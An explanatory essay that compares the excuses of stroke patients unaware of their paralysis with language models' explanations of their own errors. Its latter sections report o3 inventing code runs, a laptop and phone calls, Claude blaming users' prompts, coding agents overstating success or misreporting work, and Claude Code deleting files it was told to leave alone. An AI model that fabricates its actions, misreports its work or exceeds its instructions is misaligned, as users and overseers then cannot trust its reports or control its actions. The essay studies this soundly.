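# How patients unaware of their paralysis and language models explain their own failures

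## Unawareness of paralysis, and language models asked about their mistakes

Anosognosia is a failure to know or acknowledge one's own deficit. A striking form occurs in people paralysed on one side by a stroke. At a hospital in the Bronx, New York, an examiner held up a hand and asked a man to grab it with his useless left arm. The arm did not reach the hand, but when the examiner asked "Did you do it?" the man said yes, and claimed to have both seen and felt the movement. Antoniello and Gottesman (2019) tested 29 stroke patients, including this man, in this way in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*.

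Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain their failures when someone points them out. A law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude's reply included the sentence "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

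In this report, an excuse is an explanation of a failure that leaves out or replaces its actual cause, whether or not the speaker is sincere. The man's answer left out his paralysis. The program's answer accepted the blame, which seems like the opposite of an excuse in the everyday sense, but "carelessness" may have little to do with what went wrong in the computation.

### Anosognosia and how doctors test for it

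Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a stroke in the right half can paralyse the left arm and leg. Paralysis of one side is called hemiplegia, and partial weakness of one side is called hemiparesis. Most people with hemiplegia know they have it, but a minority say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs.

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia", from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", at a meeting of the Neurological Society in Paris on 11 June 1914. Babinski (1914), in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, described two women with left hemiplegia. When asked to move her left arm, one of them stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else", as quoted in translation by Azouvi and Peskine in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. Babinski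 spoke of patients who do not know, or seem not to know, that they are paralysed. Viader recounts in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* that he asked whether the ignorance was feigned or real, without firmly deciding. Some of his patients had dreaded paralysis for years before it came, which Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, takes as an early hint that motives play a part.

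Babinski named anosognosia but did not discover it. Several colleagues at the meeting recalled similar patients, and the Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton had written in 1896 about hemiplegic patients who had lost the feeling of movement and did not know they were paralysed. Babinski also distinguished anosognosia from anosodiaphoria, a milder state in which patients know about their paralysis but seem not to care.

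Doctors test for anosognosia mostly by talking. The examiner starts with general questions ("Why are you in the hospital?"), moves on to the limbs ("Can you move your left arm?"), and then demonstrates the problem, for instance by asking the patient to raise both arms and pointing out that one has stayed behind. The neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues turned this sequence into a four-point scale in 1986, and researchers still use it widely. The score depends on how much prompting the patient needs:

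| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (none) | Unprompted, in reply to a general question about complaints |
| 1 (mild) | Only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs |
| 2 (moderate) | Only after the examiner has demonstrated the paralysis |
| 3 (severe) | Never |

*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, a French study of stroke patients who ignore the left side of space, describes two patients at the upper end of the scale. A 69-year-old woman with a score of 2 did not mention her arm on her own. After insistent questioning she granted that it did not move well, and added "but anyway I'm not left-handed". A 63-year-old man with a score of 3 had no complaints and could not understand why nobody was helping him up to walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he took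 hold of it with his right hand and shook it vigorously.

The scale reduces a whole conversation to one number, so an interview that Berti and colleagues published in 1996 is better for studying how patients interpret a particular failed movement. If the patient denies that the left arm is impaired, the examiner says "Please, touch my hand with your left hand", and then asks "Have you done it?" The follow-up questions include "Why have you not done it?" and, for patients who claim success, "Are you sure?" Many of the excuses in the clinical literature, such as being too tired, are answers to questions like these. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel, Kopelman and colleagues, 2014) scored the interview by giving 2 points to patients who denied both the paralysis and the failed reach, and 1 point to those who denied the paralysis but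 admitted that the hand had not arrived.

### Experience, belief and consequences

A patient can admit the failed reach and still deny the paralysis. In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Aimola Davies, White and Davies (2010) explain this by distinguishing three problems: a patient may not experience the failed movement when it happens, may not acknowledge the impairment, or may not appreciate what it means for daily life.

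When somebody tries to lift a paralysed arm, vision and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) normally show that the arm is still hanging down. According to a common theory of movement, the brain also predicts what an intended movement should feel like and compares the prediction with the signals that come back, so a mismatch alerts the person to the failure. Damage to proprioception, to attention for the left side or to the comparison itself could leave a patient with no experience of having failed. Aimola Davies and colleagues call this concurrent unawareness.

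On this account, anosognosia proper is a mistaken belief about what the limb can do. It often accompanies a failure to feel the paralysis, but either can occur without the other. A patient without proprioception might work out from other evidence that the arm is paralysed. Another might vividly feel each failure to move the arm but never gain lasting knowledge of the paralysis from these experiences.

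Patients who acknowledge their paralysis can still be wrong about what it prevents them from doing. Aimola Davies and colleagues retell the case of an 89-year-old woman who, after an examiner demonstrated her paralysis, rated the strength of her left elbow and hand at zero out of ten. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her, though she could not leave her wheelchair. Examiners have to be careful with claims like hers, because a claim can seem like an overestimate and still be accurate. They also assessed a man with complete paralysis of the right side who said that he could tie a handkerchief to a ring, which seems to require two hands, and he then did it with his left hand alone.

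The Bronx patients' answers show a gap between experience and belief. All 29 scored 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale when they entered the study. After trying to grab the examiner's hand, 13 acknowledged that the arm had not moved, 9 claimed that it had, and the other 7 were silent or gave answers that fitted neither group. So nearly half registered the failure when it happened, despite being anosognosic. Conversely, of 15 patients who acknowledged their paralysis at a later examination, 4 still claimed movements that had not taken place. These numbers are small, and a "yes" to "Did you do it?" is a report of an experience, which is weaker evidence than the experience itself. Still, the results make it hard to treat what patients say about one movement as a direct expression of what they believe about the arm.

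*Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) cites rates of anosognosia from 13% to 58% among patients with damage to the right half of the brain. Much of the spread probably comes from researchers using different cutoffs. In one study of 128 recent stroke patients, 23% had anosognosia if a score of 1 counted and 9% if it did not. The stricter cutoff seems right to me, because 16 of the 17 patients with a score of 1 had mentioned another symptom first and acknowledged the weakness as soon as somebody asked about it.

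[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should begin "The stricter line seems right: 16 of the 17 patients…".]

In a study that Azouvi and Peskine cite, the rate also fell with time, from 32% three days after the stroke to 18% at one week and 5% at six months. Damage to the left half of the brain often takes away the language patients need for an interview. When one team gave such patients a test based on drawings, it found a rate of 40%, compared with 10% by interview. Even a single patient can be hard to classify. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, note that patients may answer appropriately and then lapse into unawareness moments later, and that repeated interviews can teach them the expected answers.

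### How a language model answers a question about its own mistake

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on text. Its input is the context: the text available to it at that point, including the conversation so far. Its output is a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. For a reply made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, following a context c, the probability of the whole is a product:

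P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token therefore depends on the text before it. When a user asks about an earlier answer, the question is added to the context and the network generates text to follow it, as with any other question.

Suppose a model says that 17 times 24 is 308, when the right answer is 408. The user asks what went wrong, and the model replies that it forgot to carry the one. This fits the error, since anyone who adds 68 to 340 on paper and drops the carry gets 308. A person would also be likely to write this, and training on human writing makes a model likely to produce such sentences. The reply doesn't show that the network added in columns or carried digits at all.

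If the same model continues the same text, some trace of how it arrived at 308 may still be available when it generates the explanation. Language models are usually transformers, which compute intermediate values at every token and can use many of them when processing later tokens. Only experiments can settle whether the explanation uses any such trace.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before the answer. They generate this reasoning trace by the same token-by-token procedure, and it can influence the answer because it enters the context. Some systems remove the trace before the next turn, so the context then contains the model's earlier answer but not the reasoning that preceded it.

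A coding agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. The software adds the result of each command to the model's context, and the model writes the next one, often over many steps, before it reports what it did. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. The developer had asked it to rebuild a test copy of some software and leave the working files alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that 614 folders in the test copy were pointers to the working files, and the agent's clean-up followed them and deleted what it found there.

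The agent's message to the developer, "I broke something", was accurate, and an agent can normally generate such a report from the commands and results in its context. "Carelessness", in the law professor's case, is harder to trace to anything. A record of commands can show which files a program deleted, but not that the program was careless, and it may not show why the network produced one command rather than another.

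A true explanation does not establish access, meaning a route by which the actual cause can shape the explanation, because a guess can also be true. A better test, for both patients and models, is whether the explanation would have changed if the cause had been different. For example, would the program still have attributed the loss of the professor's files to carelessness if they had disappeared for some other reason? The man in the Bronx said that his arm had moved, as he presumably would have if it had. Nobody can feel a brain lesion, so the relevant cause in his case is the paralysis, which he could have learned about from sight, from feeling or from his doctors. For a model, the possible routes are the context and the network's intermediate values.

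## What patients say when a failed movement is pointed out

Most of the explanations on record are replies to a doctor's question, and many survive because the doctor found them odd enough to write down. They fall roughly into six kinds, which differ in how much of the failure the patient concedes:

| What the patient does | Typical answer | What the patient concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims success | "It's up in the air" | Nothing |
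| Cites a minor cause | "I have arthritis" | The arm did not move, or moved badly |
| Cites unwillingness | "I didn't want to" | The arm did not move |
| Plays the problem down | "It's a little problem" | Some weakness |
| Uses the other hand | Claps with one hand | Nothing |
| Disowns the limb | "That's your hand" | In some cases, even the paralysis |

One patient can give several of these kinds of answer. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes a 76-year-old Californian, Mrs M., who gave two within minutes to the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran. He asked her to point at a student with her left hand, and she did not move. When he asked why not, she hesitated for the first time in the interview and said, "Because I didn't want to." A little later she looked at the hand in her lap and said it belonged to her son, who was miles away.

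### Claiming that the arm moved

When Babinski told one of his patients to raise her paralysed arm, she exclaimed "Voilà, c'est fait" ("There, it's done"). The neurologist Todd Feinberg repeats the story in *Deconstructing the Self*, a chapter of his book *Altered Egos*, next to transcripts of his own interviews. Feinberg asked a patient named Rodney to raise his left arm, and it stayed on the bed. Rodney said that it was up in the air, though "not too high", and pointed with his right hand to a spot two and a half feet above the bed. After Feinberg told him to put the arm down, Rodney pointed to where it really lay.

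Rodney may have been trying to please the doctor, but he did more than say yes. He said how high his arm was and then claimed to have lowered it. Another of Ramachandran's patients, Mrs D., said that her left hand was pointing at his nose and that she could see it about two inches away. When he asked her to clap, she made clapping movements with only her right hand and told him that she was clapping successfully.

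An illusory limb movement is a patient's claim to have just moved a paralysed limb. Feinberg, Roane and Ali (2000), in *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found such claims in 5 of 11 patients with a recent stroke in the right half of the brain and a nearly or completely paralysed left arm. Patients with more severe anosognosia were more likely to make them (p = 0.002). The claims were also associated with neglect, a disorder of attention in which patients ignore the left side of space (p < 0.05), and with a failure to recognise the arm as their own (p < 0.01).

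Eleven patients are too few to establish a rate, and all of them had been referred to a service that specialises in behavioural symptoms, where unusual cases are more likely. The link with anosognosia is partly a matter of logic, because someone who thinks the arm has just gone up is unlikely to call it paralysed. But a few of the Bronx patients acknowledged their paralysis and still claimed movements. The link with disowning the arm is more surprising, because the same patients tended to say both "I moved my arm" and "that is not my arm", which seem to conflict.

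Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, cite somewhat similar rates. About a third of patients claimed they had moved after trying to move one arm, and about half claimed this after trying to move both. The figure for one arm is close to the 9 of 29 patients in the Bronx and may come from the same people, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Some patients claim success only afterwards. Mrs R., a former journalist in her seventies, repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace for Ramachandran. She later told a student that the nice Indian doctor had asked her to tie a lace and that she had done it, "with both hands".

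### Arthritis, tiredness and not wanting to

Patients who admit that the arm did not move often blame something ordinary. Azouvi and Peskine note that some say they are too tired or not interested. Feinberg's patients often called the arm "lazy" or "a little tired". Ramachandran quotes "I have arthritis" and "I don't feel like moving it right now" in *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression* (1996). Other patients suggest a sprain or a fracture.

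Some of these statements may be true, since many stroke patients are old and arthritis is common in old people. Langer and Bogousslavsky observe that patients often blame an ailment they have or have had. A patient can be right about having arthritis but wrong that it explains why the arm stayed on the bed, which makes such answers hard to score. According to Beccherle and colleagues, some researchers give a 1.5 on Bisiach's scale to patients who report trouble moving but blame worn joints or an old operation. This score is halfway between those for patients who need a direct question to acknowledge the problem and patients who need a demonstration.

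In an experiment that Shreeve describes, Ramachandran offered Mrs M. and two other patients with anosognosia a choice of tasks. They could earn a small prize for a one-handed task, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt, or a larger prize for a two-handed task, such as tying a bow or cutting a circle out of paper. They chose the two-handed task in 15 of 16 trials. They fumbled with the laces or the scissors, then either said nothing or offered an excuse, such as "I guess my arthritis is acting up" or "I've never been very ambidextrous." The second is a strange reason for being unable to tie a bow, since people who strongly favour one hand can still tie bows.

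The patients showed no surprise or frustration, and they kept choosing two-handed tasks after failing at them. Two comparison patients, who also had a paralysed left side and neglect but no anosognosia, chose the one-handed task without hesitation. The experiment included only five people, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. But the patients also acted as if they had two working hands, and went without candy as a result, which shows that these excuses were not just a way of getting through an interview.

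Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) assessed 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia in a larger study, *Anosognosia for plegia*. The patients with anosognosia often justified their failures with bizarre remarks, such as "I should use a robot" or "My arm has a cold". The other patients did not, which also suggests that failure alone does not prompt such answers.

"I didn't want to" is harder for other people to check than a claim of arthritis. An X-ray can show whether a joint is worn, but the evidence of what Mrs M. wanted comes mainly from her own account. The answer also presents an inability as a decision, so the patient can keep believing that the arm works.

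It can be hard to tell whether a patient means a reply as an explanation. Feinberg asked Patsy, a woman in her sixties who insisted her left side was not weak, to touch her nose with her left hand. She didn't move, and she didn't answer when he asked whether she was doing it. He suggested this might point to some weakness, and she disagreed. When he pressed her for a reason, she said she thought she was a comedian and would "probably make an obscene gesture". She may have been explaining herself, or joking to end an uncomfortable conversation.

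### Playing the problem down, or using the other hand

Patients may also admit to a problem but play it down. Langer and Bogousslavsky give the example of a patient who calls it a "little problem", like a recent cold. The US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas had a stroke in 1974 that paralysed his left side. Shreeve writes that Douglas first called the paralysis a myth and some weeks later was inviting reporters to join him on hikes. When a visitor asked about his left leg, he went beyond playing down the problem and claimed success, saying he had been kicking 40-yard field goals with it.

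Jack, a 64-year-old construction worker whom Feinberg interviewed, had a completely paralysed left arm. He knew the doctors thought he had had a stroke, but he disagreed because he would "feel a lot worse" if they were right. His argument is sensible but rests on a bad premise, since someone whose brain no longer registers the left side properly may feel fine after a stroke.

Other patients of Feinberg's also answered by describing what the doctors or other people thought. One mentioned "a rumor on the floor" about the paralysis, and added that rumours are unreliable. Another said the doctors "seem to think some paralysis has set in". When Feinberg asked whether he agreed, the patient said he didn't know, because he was not the expert.

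There is less evidence that patients substitute the good hand for the bad one. Mrs D.'s one-handed clap is the clearest example, because she said the clapping had worked. The French patient who shook his left hand with his right is another. Patsy touched her nose with her right hand, but Feinberg had not yet told her which hand to use. Switching hands can also be sensible. The man who tied a handkerchief to a ring with his one good hand knew about his paralysis and had learned to work around it. So a switch counts as an excuse only if the patient thinks it was the movement the examiner asked for.

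### Saying that the arm belongs to someone else

Somatoparaphrenia is the belief that one's own limb belongs to another person. Feinberg uses the broader term asomatognosia for any failure to recognise part of one's own body. He has examined more than a hundred people with this condition, and none of them found a right arm or leg foreign because of damage to the left half of the brain.

One patient, Mirna, was a woman in her seventies who ignored things on her left. Feinberg therefore stood on her right and moved her left hand across to where she could see it. She said it was the back of Feinberg's hand. He told her it was hers, and she said she wouldn't believe him. He then checked whether she had trouble recognizing body parts in general. She could identify her own right hand, both of Feinberg's hands, and pictures of hands, feet, eyes and ears. Her mistake concerned only the left side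 of her own body, and it persisted despite correction.

At other times Mirna said that the arm belonged to her husband, who had been dead for years. She said he had left her his hands "like he left his clothes", and that they used to fall on her chest at night and scratch her, so she had put them in the garbage two days earlier. Another patient, Sonya, said only that the hand was "not mine", and when Feinberg asked what she would call it, she answered "A strange." Jack thought his hand was probably his mother-in-law's. In Feinberg's experience, women tend to say the arm belongs to a man, often their husband, and men tend to say it belongs to a daughter or a mother-in-law.

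The best-known exchange of this sort comes from Edoardo Bisiach, the author of the four-point scale. A 74-year-old man kept telling the examining doctor that his left hand was the doctor's. In Shreeve's account, the doctor took the paralysed hand between his own two hands, held all three up and asked whose they were. "Your hands", the man said. The doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands. The patient replied that a hand is the extremity of an arm, and "Since you have three arms, it follows that you must have three hands." His reasoning was valid, but he accepted its absurd conclusion instead of rejecting the premise that the doctor had three arms.

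Some patients notice a conflict between what they see and what they feel. In 1937 Clarence Olsen described a woman who denied owning her left limbs even after he showed her that the arm joined her shoulder. She agreed that the limbs looked like hers. "But my eyes and my feelings don't agree, and I must believe my feelings", she said.

Patients who describe a paralysed limb in strange words do not always hold a strange belief about it. Edwin Weinstein, who published a series of studies of denial with Robert Kahn from the 1950s on, recorded patients who called a paralysed arm "dead wood", "a piece of rusty machinery" or "a canary claw, yellow and shrivelled". He interpreted these phrases as metaphors for how the patients felt about themselves. Feinberg's patient Shirley called her left arm her Pet Rock, because it just sat there. When Feinberg asked whether it was really a Pet Rock, she said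 "No, it's my hand" and explained that the joke was a way of coping. Mirna had kept to her story when asked much the same question. Without a follow-up question, a doctor might have grouped the two women together.

Disowning an arm is not obviously an excuse, either. Patients often do it in reply to "What is this?" rather than "Why didn't it move?" Mirna knew that she had had a stroke and even that her left side was paralysed, so her claim about her husband's hands was not a way to avoid admitting it. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite evidence that patients can disown a limb without denying the paralysis, and can deny the paralysis without disowning the limb. This is compatible with the link that Feinberg, Roane and Ali found, since two symptoms can often occur together even if some patients have only one.

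In other cases, disowning the limb does account for the failure. *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind* (Blakeslee, 2005) describes a man who said his motionless arm was not his own. When the neuropsychologist Anna Berti asked whose it was, he said "Yours," which would mean he had not failed to move his own arm.

### How common each answer is

There are good figures for how many patients deny their paralysis, but few for what they say instead. Willanger, Danielsen and Ankerhus (1981) studied 55 people admitted to hospital with a stroke in the right half of the brain, and Aimola Davies and colleagues summarise the results. The researchers first asked general questions, then whether the patients could move their limbs. They had anyone who still did not report a problem try to move the affected limb and immediately comment on the attempt. Eleven patients then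 admitted that they could not move it or had some difficulty, though the admission usually did not last. Fourteen still denied the weakness after at least three demonstrations.

So a quarter of the whole group, and more than half of those who needed a demonstration, kept denying their impairment despite repeated evidence. Willanger and colleagues included people with slight or moderate weakness as well as complete paralysis, and someone who can still lift an arm a little has better grounds for saying that it works. The proportion of fully paralysed patients who persist in denial could therefore be different.

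Other large studies also mostly sort patients by degree of awareness. Nathanson and colleagues (1952) found anosognosia in 28 of 76 patients with hemiplegia, and Cutting (1978) found it in 31 of 70, according to figures collected by Aimola Davies and colleagues. These totals do not separate patients who blamed tiredness from those who claimed to have moved. Cutting did routinely ask about disowning the arm, including whether it felt strange, whether it seemed to belong to someone else and whether the patient ever called it names.

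In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) examined 58 patients and asked, among other things, whether a limb felt paralysed, weak or tired. They combined the answers into a single score from 0 to 11. This is a reasonable way to measure severity, but the score doesn't show which patients said a limb felt tired.

Usable counts exist only for claims of movement, and even these come from a few dozen people. For answers that cite arthritis, tiredness, unwillingness or the use of the other hand, the evidence seems to be anecdotal. The anecdotes show that patients give these excuses, and that independent observers have heard them for a century, but not which excuses are more common.

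### When the examiner keeps asking

A clear demonstration of the paralysis often did not convince patients, though some clinicians expected it to. Langer and Bogousslavsky write that patients' explanations may become more entrenched and elaborate as the challenge continues. Berti similarly told Blakeslee that patients who are prodded for hours will make up stories to explain why they did not act.

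These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, and the questioning may have caused some of the elaboration. Mirna's story about her husband's hands grew mostly in response to Feinberg's questions about what had happened to them, what she had done with them, where they were now and why she had got rid of them. A patient who answers every question will end up with a long story, whether or not being challenged has strengthened the belief.

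Other patients concede that they are paralyzed and then deny it again. Langer and Bogousslavsky retell the case of a woman with left hemiplegia who was sure her fingers would move if she only tried. She asked the doctor if he had noticed them moving, and advised him to step aside so that her left leg wouldn't kick him. After repeated confrontation she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When the doctor asked very soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said "No."

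She conceded because of the doctor's opinion, not because she had noticed anything about her arm, which may be why the concession was so brief. Azouvi and Peskine describe other patients who acknowledge the weakness while the examiner is demonstrating it and deny it again a few minutes later. Such reversals are a problem for Bisiach's scale, because the woman would score a 2 or a 3 depending on when the doctor stopped asking.

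Lasting change tends to come over days or weeks, often in stages. Rodney first said that his arm was in the air, later that he could lift it only "two inches off the bed", and finally that he could not lift it at all. A week after her joke about the obscene gesture, Patsy told Feinberg that she had had "a slight stroke", and asked whether there was a version of Alcoholics Anonymous where stroke patients have to admit their strokes. Feinberg writes that patients typically first concede that their doctors believe they are paralyzed, then accept the paralysis themselves but expect to be jogging within a week, and only later grasp what it means for their lives.

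The answers can also change within minutes, without anyone persuading the patient. Bisiach treated a woman in her eighties who said that her left arm was her mother's, left behind in the bed when her mother went home from the hospital. He poured cold water into her left ear, which stimulates the organs of balance and, through them, parts of the brain. She then said that the arm was her own. Over a series of trials, the effect lasted between 15 seconds and two hours before she went back to her earlier answer. "Look, it's queer, but that's how it is", she said.

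Ramachandran tried the same procedure on Mrs M. She now said, correctly, that the arm was hers and had been paralysed for several days. Several hours later she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it.

According to Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, he also injected harmless salt water into a patient's left arm and told her it was a paralysing anaesthetic. She then acknowledged that the arm was paralysed. This preliminary result comes from one patient, but it suggests that she could report the lack of movement when she had a temporary and harmless reason for it. Such patients' excuses alone cannot show whether they know about their paralysis all along.

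### Missed targets and silence

Patients also give similar excuses for failures that don't involve a paralysed arm. In a cancellation test, patients with neglect are asked to cross out every line or letter on a sheet of paper. They use their good hand but miss the targets on the left. When an examiner asks why they missed so many, some say "I was tired" or "This task was boring", according to Zebhauser, Vernet and colleagues (2019), in *Visuospatial Neglect*. One of Feinberg's patients said of the missed lines "Oh, those don't count!" and still refused to cross them out.

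Other patients suspect the examiner and, on discovering a new target, may ask "Did you just put that letter there?" or "Did you trick me?" The question makes sense from the patient's point of view, since a letter seems to have appeared that was not there a moment ago. As with the paralysed arm, these remarks are illustrations, and Zebhauser and colleagues give no numbers for them. Still, they make it unlikely that the excuses depend on something specific to limbs. Some patients who deny that they are blind also invent what they cannot see, like the woman who described Feinberg's white shirt as navy blue and white.

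Many patients offer no excuse. A patient of Babinski's neither moved nor spoke, as if the request concerned someone else. Ramachandran's patients sometimes put down the laces or the scissors without a word. In the Bronx, nearly half of the patients acknowledged the failed reach. When Feinberg asked patients whose arm it was, some said they had no idea, with replies such as "How should I know? You're the doctor!" Azouvi and Peskine describe patients who seem indifferent when an examiner points out that their words and actions don't match. Doctors are much more likely to publish an elaborate excuse, such as the three-handed physician, than a case where the patient offered none, so the published cases probably make people with anosognosia look more inventive than they usually are.

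## What language models say when an error is pointed out

People have collected models' excuses, like patients' excuses, by writing down the odd ones, so we can't tell from the examples how common each kind is. Models' explanations are easier to check than patients', though, because the software around the models often logs every message and command. Researchers can compare an explanation with the log and sample conversations at random instead of relying on the memorable ones.

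The excuses fall roughly into four kinds, and patients give fairly close equivalents of three of them:

| What the model does | Example | Nearest answer from a patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blames a tool, an input or a copying slip | The right number got lost in copying | "I have arthritis" |
| Claims success | "All clean", after a check that did not show this | "It's up in the air" |
| Changes the task | Edits one part of a program and reports a change to another | Claps with one hand |
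| Accepts blame and names a cause | "I'm thinking of an outdated version" | None that is close |

### A prime number divisible by 3

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, meaning that it wrote a reasoning trace. Human testers and AI programs talked to it shortly before its release, and the researchers searched the transcripts for strange behaviour. The model often claimed to have run computer code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests.

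In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a prime number. It gave a large number and said it had used Python, a programming language, to generate it. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 maintained that the program had found a genuine prime, but said that o3 itself had made an error copying the number into the chat. The user asked for the genuine prime, and o3 replied that it had closed the Python session, so the number was gone.

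A copying slip would explain the error surprisingly well. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so changing one digit of a large prime at random produces a multiple of 3 about a third of the time. The excuse is still false, because there was no program and so nothing to copy. o3's next excuse, that the session had been closed, would explain why it could not produce the prime it claimed to have found. A human programmer might truthfully give either excuse, and a user who did not know which tools o3 had could not have ruled them out.

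In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have used a laptop. TechSpot reports that o3 specified a 2021 MacBook Pro, and Futurism quotes Transluce as saying that o3 also claimed to copy the results from the laptop into ChatGPT. The transcripts show that the claim recurred, but not how often ordinary users should expect it, because the testers were looking for false claims.

Ordinary users came across similar claims after o3's release, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of them in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. In one case, o3 told a man looking for oatmeal that it had made several phone calls to check the details of a café, although it had taken only eight seconds to reply. When another user asked for the sources behind a statistic about Fulbright scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. But when a third user questioned some details about an Airbnb host, o3 admitted that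 it had made them up.

The Transluce researchers offered several hypotheses about the causes of these false claims, without settling on one. Some apply to language models in general. Training on text teaches a model to produce plausible statements, whether or not they are true. Later training rewards replies that people or programs rate highly, and a rater may not be able to tell whether the model ran its code. A user who asks "How did you run the code?" assumes that the model ran code, and models tend to go along with such assumptions, a form of sycophancy. A model that had a code tool during much of its training may also behave as if it still had one when it doesn't.

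Two hypotheses apply more to reasoning models. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to how well its outputs score. If only correct final answers score, training doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't solve a problem or penalize it for describing work it didn't do. According to TechSpot, Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who had worked at OpenAI, suggested that this training may amplify problems that earlier methods had reduced. OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" into why its newer reasoning models were making more false statements.

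The last hypothesis concerns o3's access to its own reasoning. The system discarded the reasoning trace between turns, so o3 could not read it when the user asked where the number had come from. The model could still have admitted that it did not know, but it had learned from human writing, which is full of people explaining how they got a number.

If this hypothesis is right, a model could lose the best available evidence of why its answer was wrong. Mowshowitz quotes a user who gave o3 a hard puzzle and saw a statement in its trace that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy him. That statement would be missing from the context one turn later. Discarded reasoning explains the laptop less well, because a model doesn't need a record of its earlier reasoning to avoid mentioning a computer it never had.

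### Blaming the user's prompt

A model can also blame its input. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 online post about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, describes a prompt containing only the words "see the below" and, on the next line, a dash. There is nothing below the dash, but Claude replies as if there were. *What Claude Saw Below* adds that Claude answered questions nobody had asked and sometimes reflected on its own identity. When users ask Claude why it wrote this text, it consistently says the text came from their prompt.

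Some Reddit users suspected that Claude was showing them other people's prompts. If so, Claude's explanation would be nearly right, since the text would have come from a prompt, though not from theirs. The writer of the first post initially thought so too, but now favours the theory that Claude treats the message as unfinished and fills in the rest. A model that has had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, does this with any input. According to the post, if the user asks Claude to see "the math proof below" or "the story below", it produces a proof or a story. This supports the second theory, because text leaked from strangers would be unlikely to match the request.

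The explanation misdescribes the conversation, since the user can scroll up and see that the prompt was three words and a dash. But if the network generated the text as a continuation of the user's message, then "it came from your prompt" has some connection to what happened. The explanation might reflect something about the computation, or it might be a guess that any reader would make on finding a reply to a missing text. The posts aren't enough to tell which.

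Patients with neglect who ask the examiner "Did you just put that letter there?" react similarly. Both they and Claude attribute something unexpected to the other person in the conversation. But the patient has noticed a real letter, while Claude attributes something it made up to the user.

### What coding agents report about their work

Coding agents provide better evidence than chat transcripts because they leave records of what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They started with 1,221 passages that another team had marked as inaccurate self-reports. They kept only the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error or corrected the claim. This left 395 claims,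 and they could classify 339 of them by comparing the agent's report with its records.

Overstated success was by far the largest category, with 235 claims (69.3%). In 45 claims (13.3%), the agent misreported something it had observed, such as a count or the result of a check. In 42 (12.4%), it gave a faulty technical explanation, and in 28 (8.3%), it credited real work or information to the wrong place. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

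In a typical overstatement, a coding agent was working on a developer's program that couldn't find certain tables in its database. The agent added code meant to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its code only after that, and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

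In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to connect to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In a third case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done".

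These agents had done real work but overstated what it achieved, whereas the patient Rodney said that his arm was in the air while it lay on the bed. An agent that wrongly claims success has usually inferred it from something that did happen, such as an edit or a passing test, and the last step of the inference is wrong. The prime number example is closer to Rodney's case, because o3 had not run any program. Yang and colleagues found some reports of actions that never took place, but the subtype they belong to has only 13 of the 339 claims, and it also includes wrong accounts of when something happened or what it changed.

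Some agents in effect changed the task. One developer wanted an error message to appear on a card, not only when the user hovered over it. The agent edited a list on the settings page and then reported that the message would appear on the card. Like the patient who clapped with one hand, it described a different action as the requested one. It may have confused the two parts of the program, since it had also misidentified some code the developer had shown it.

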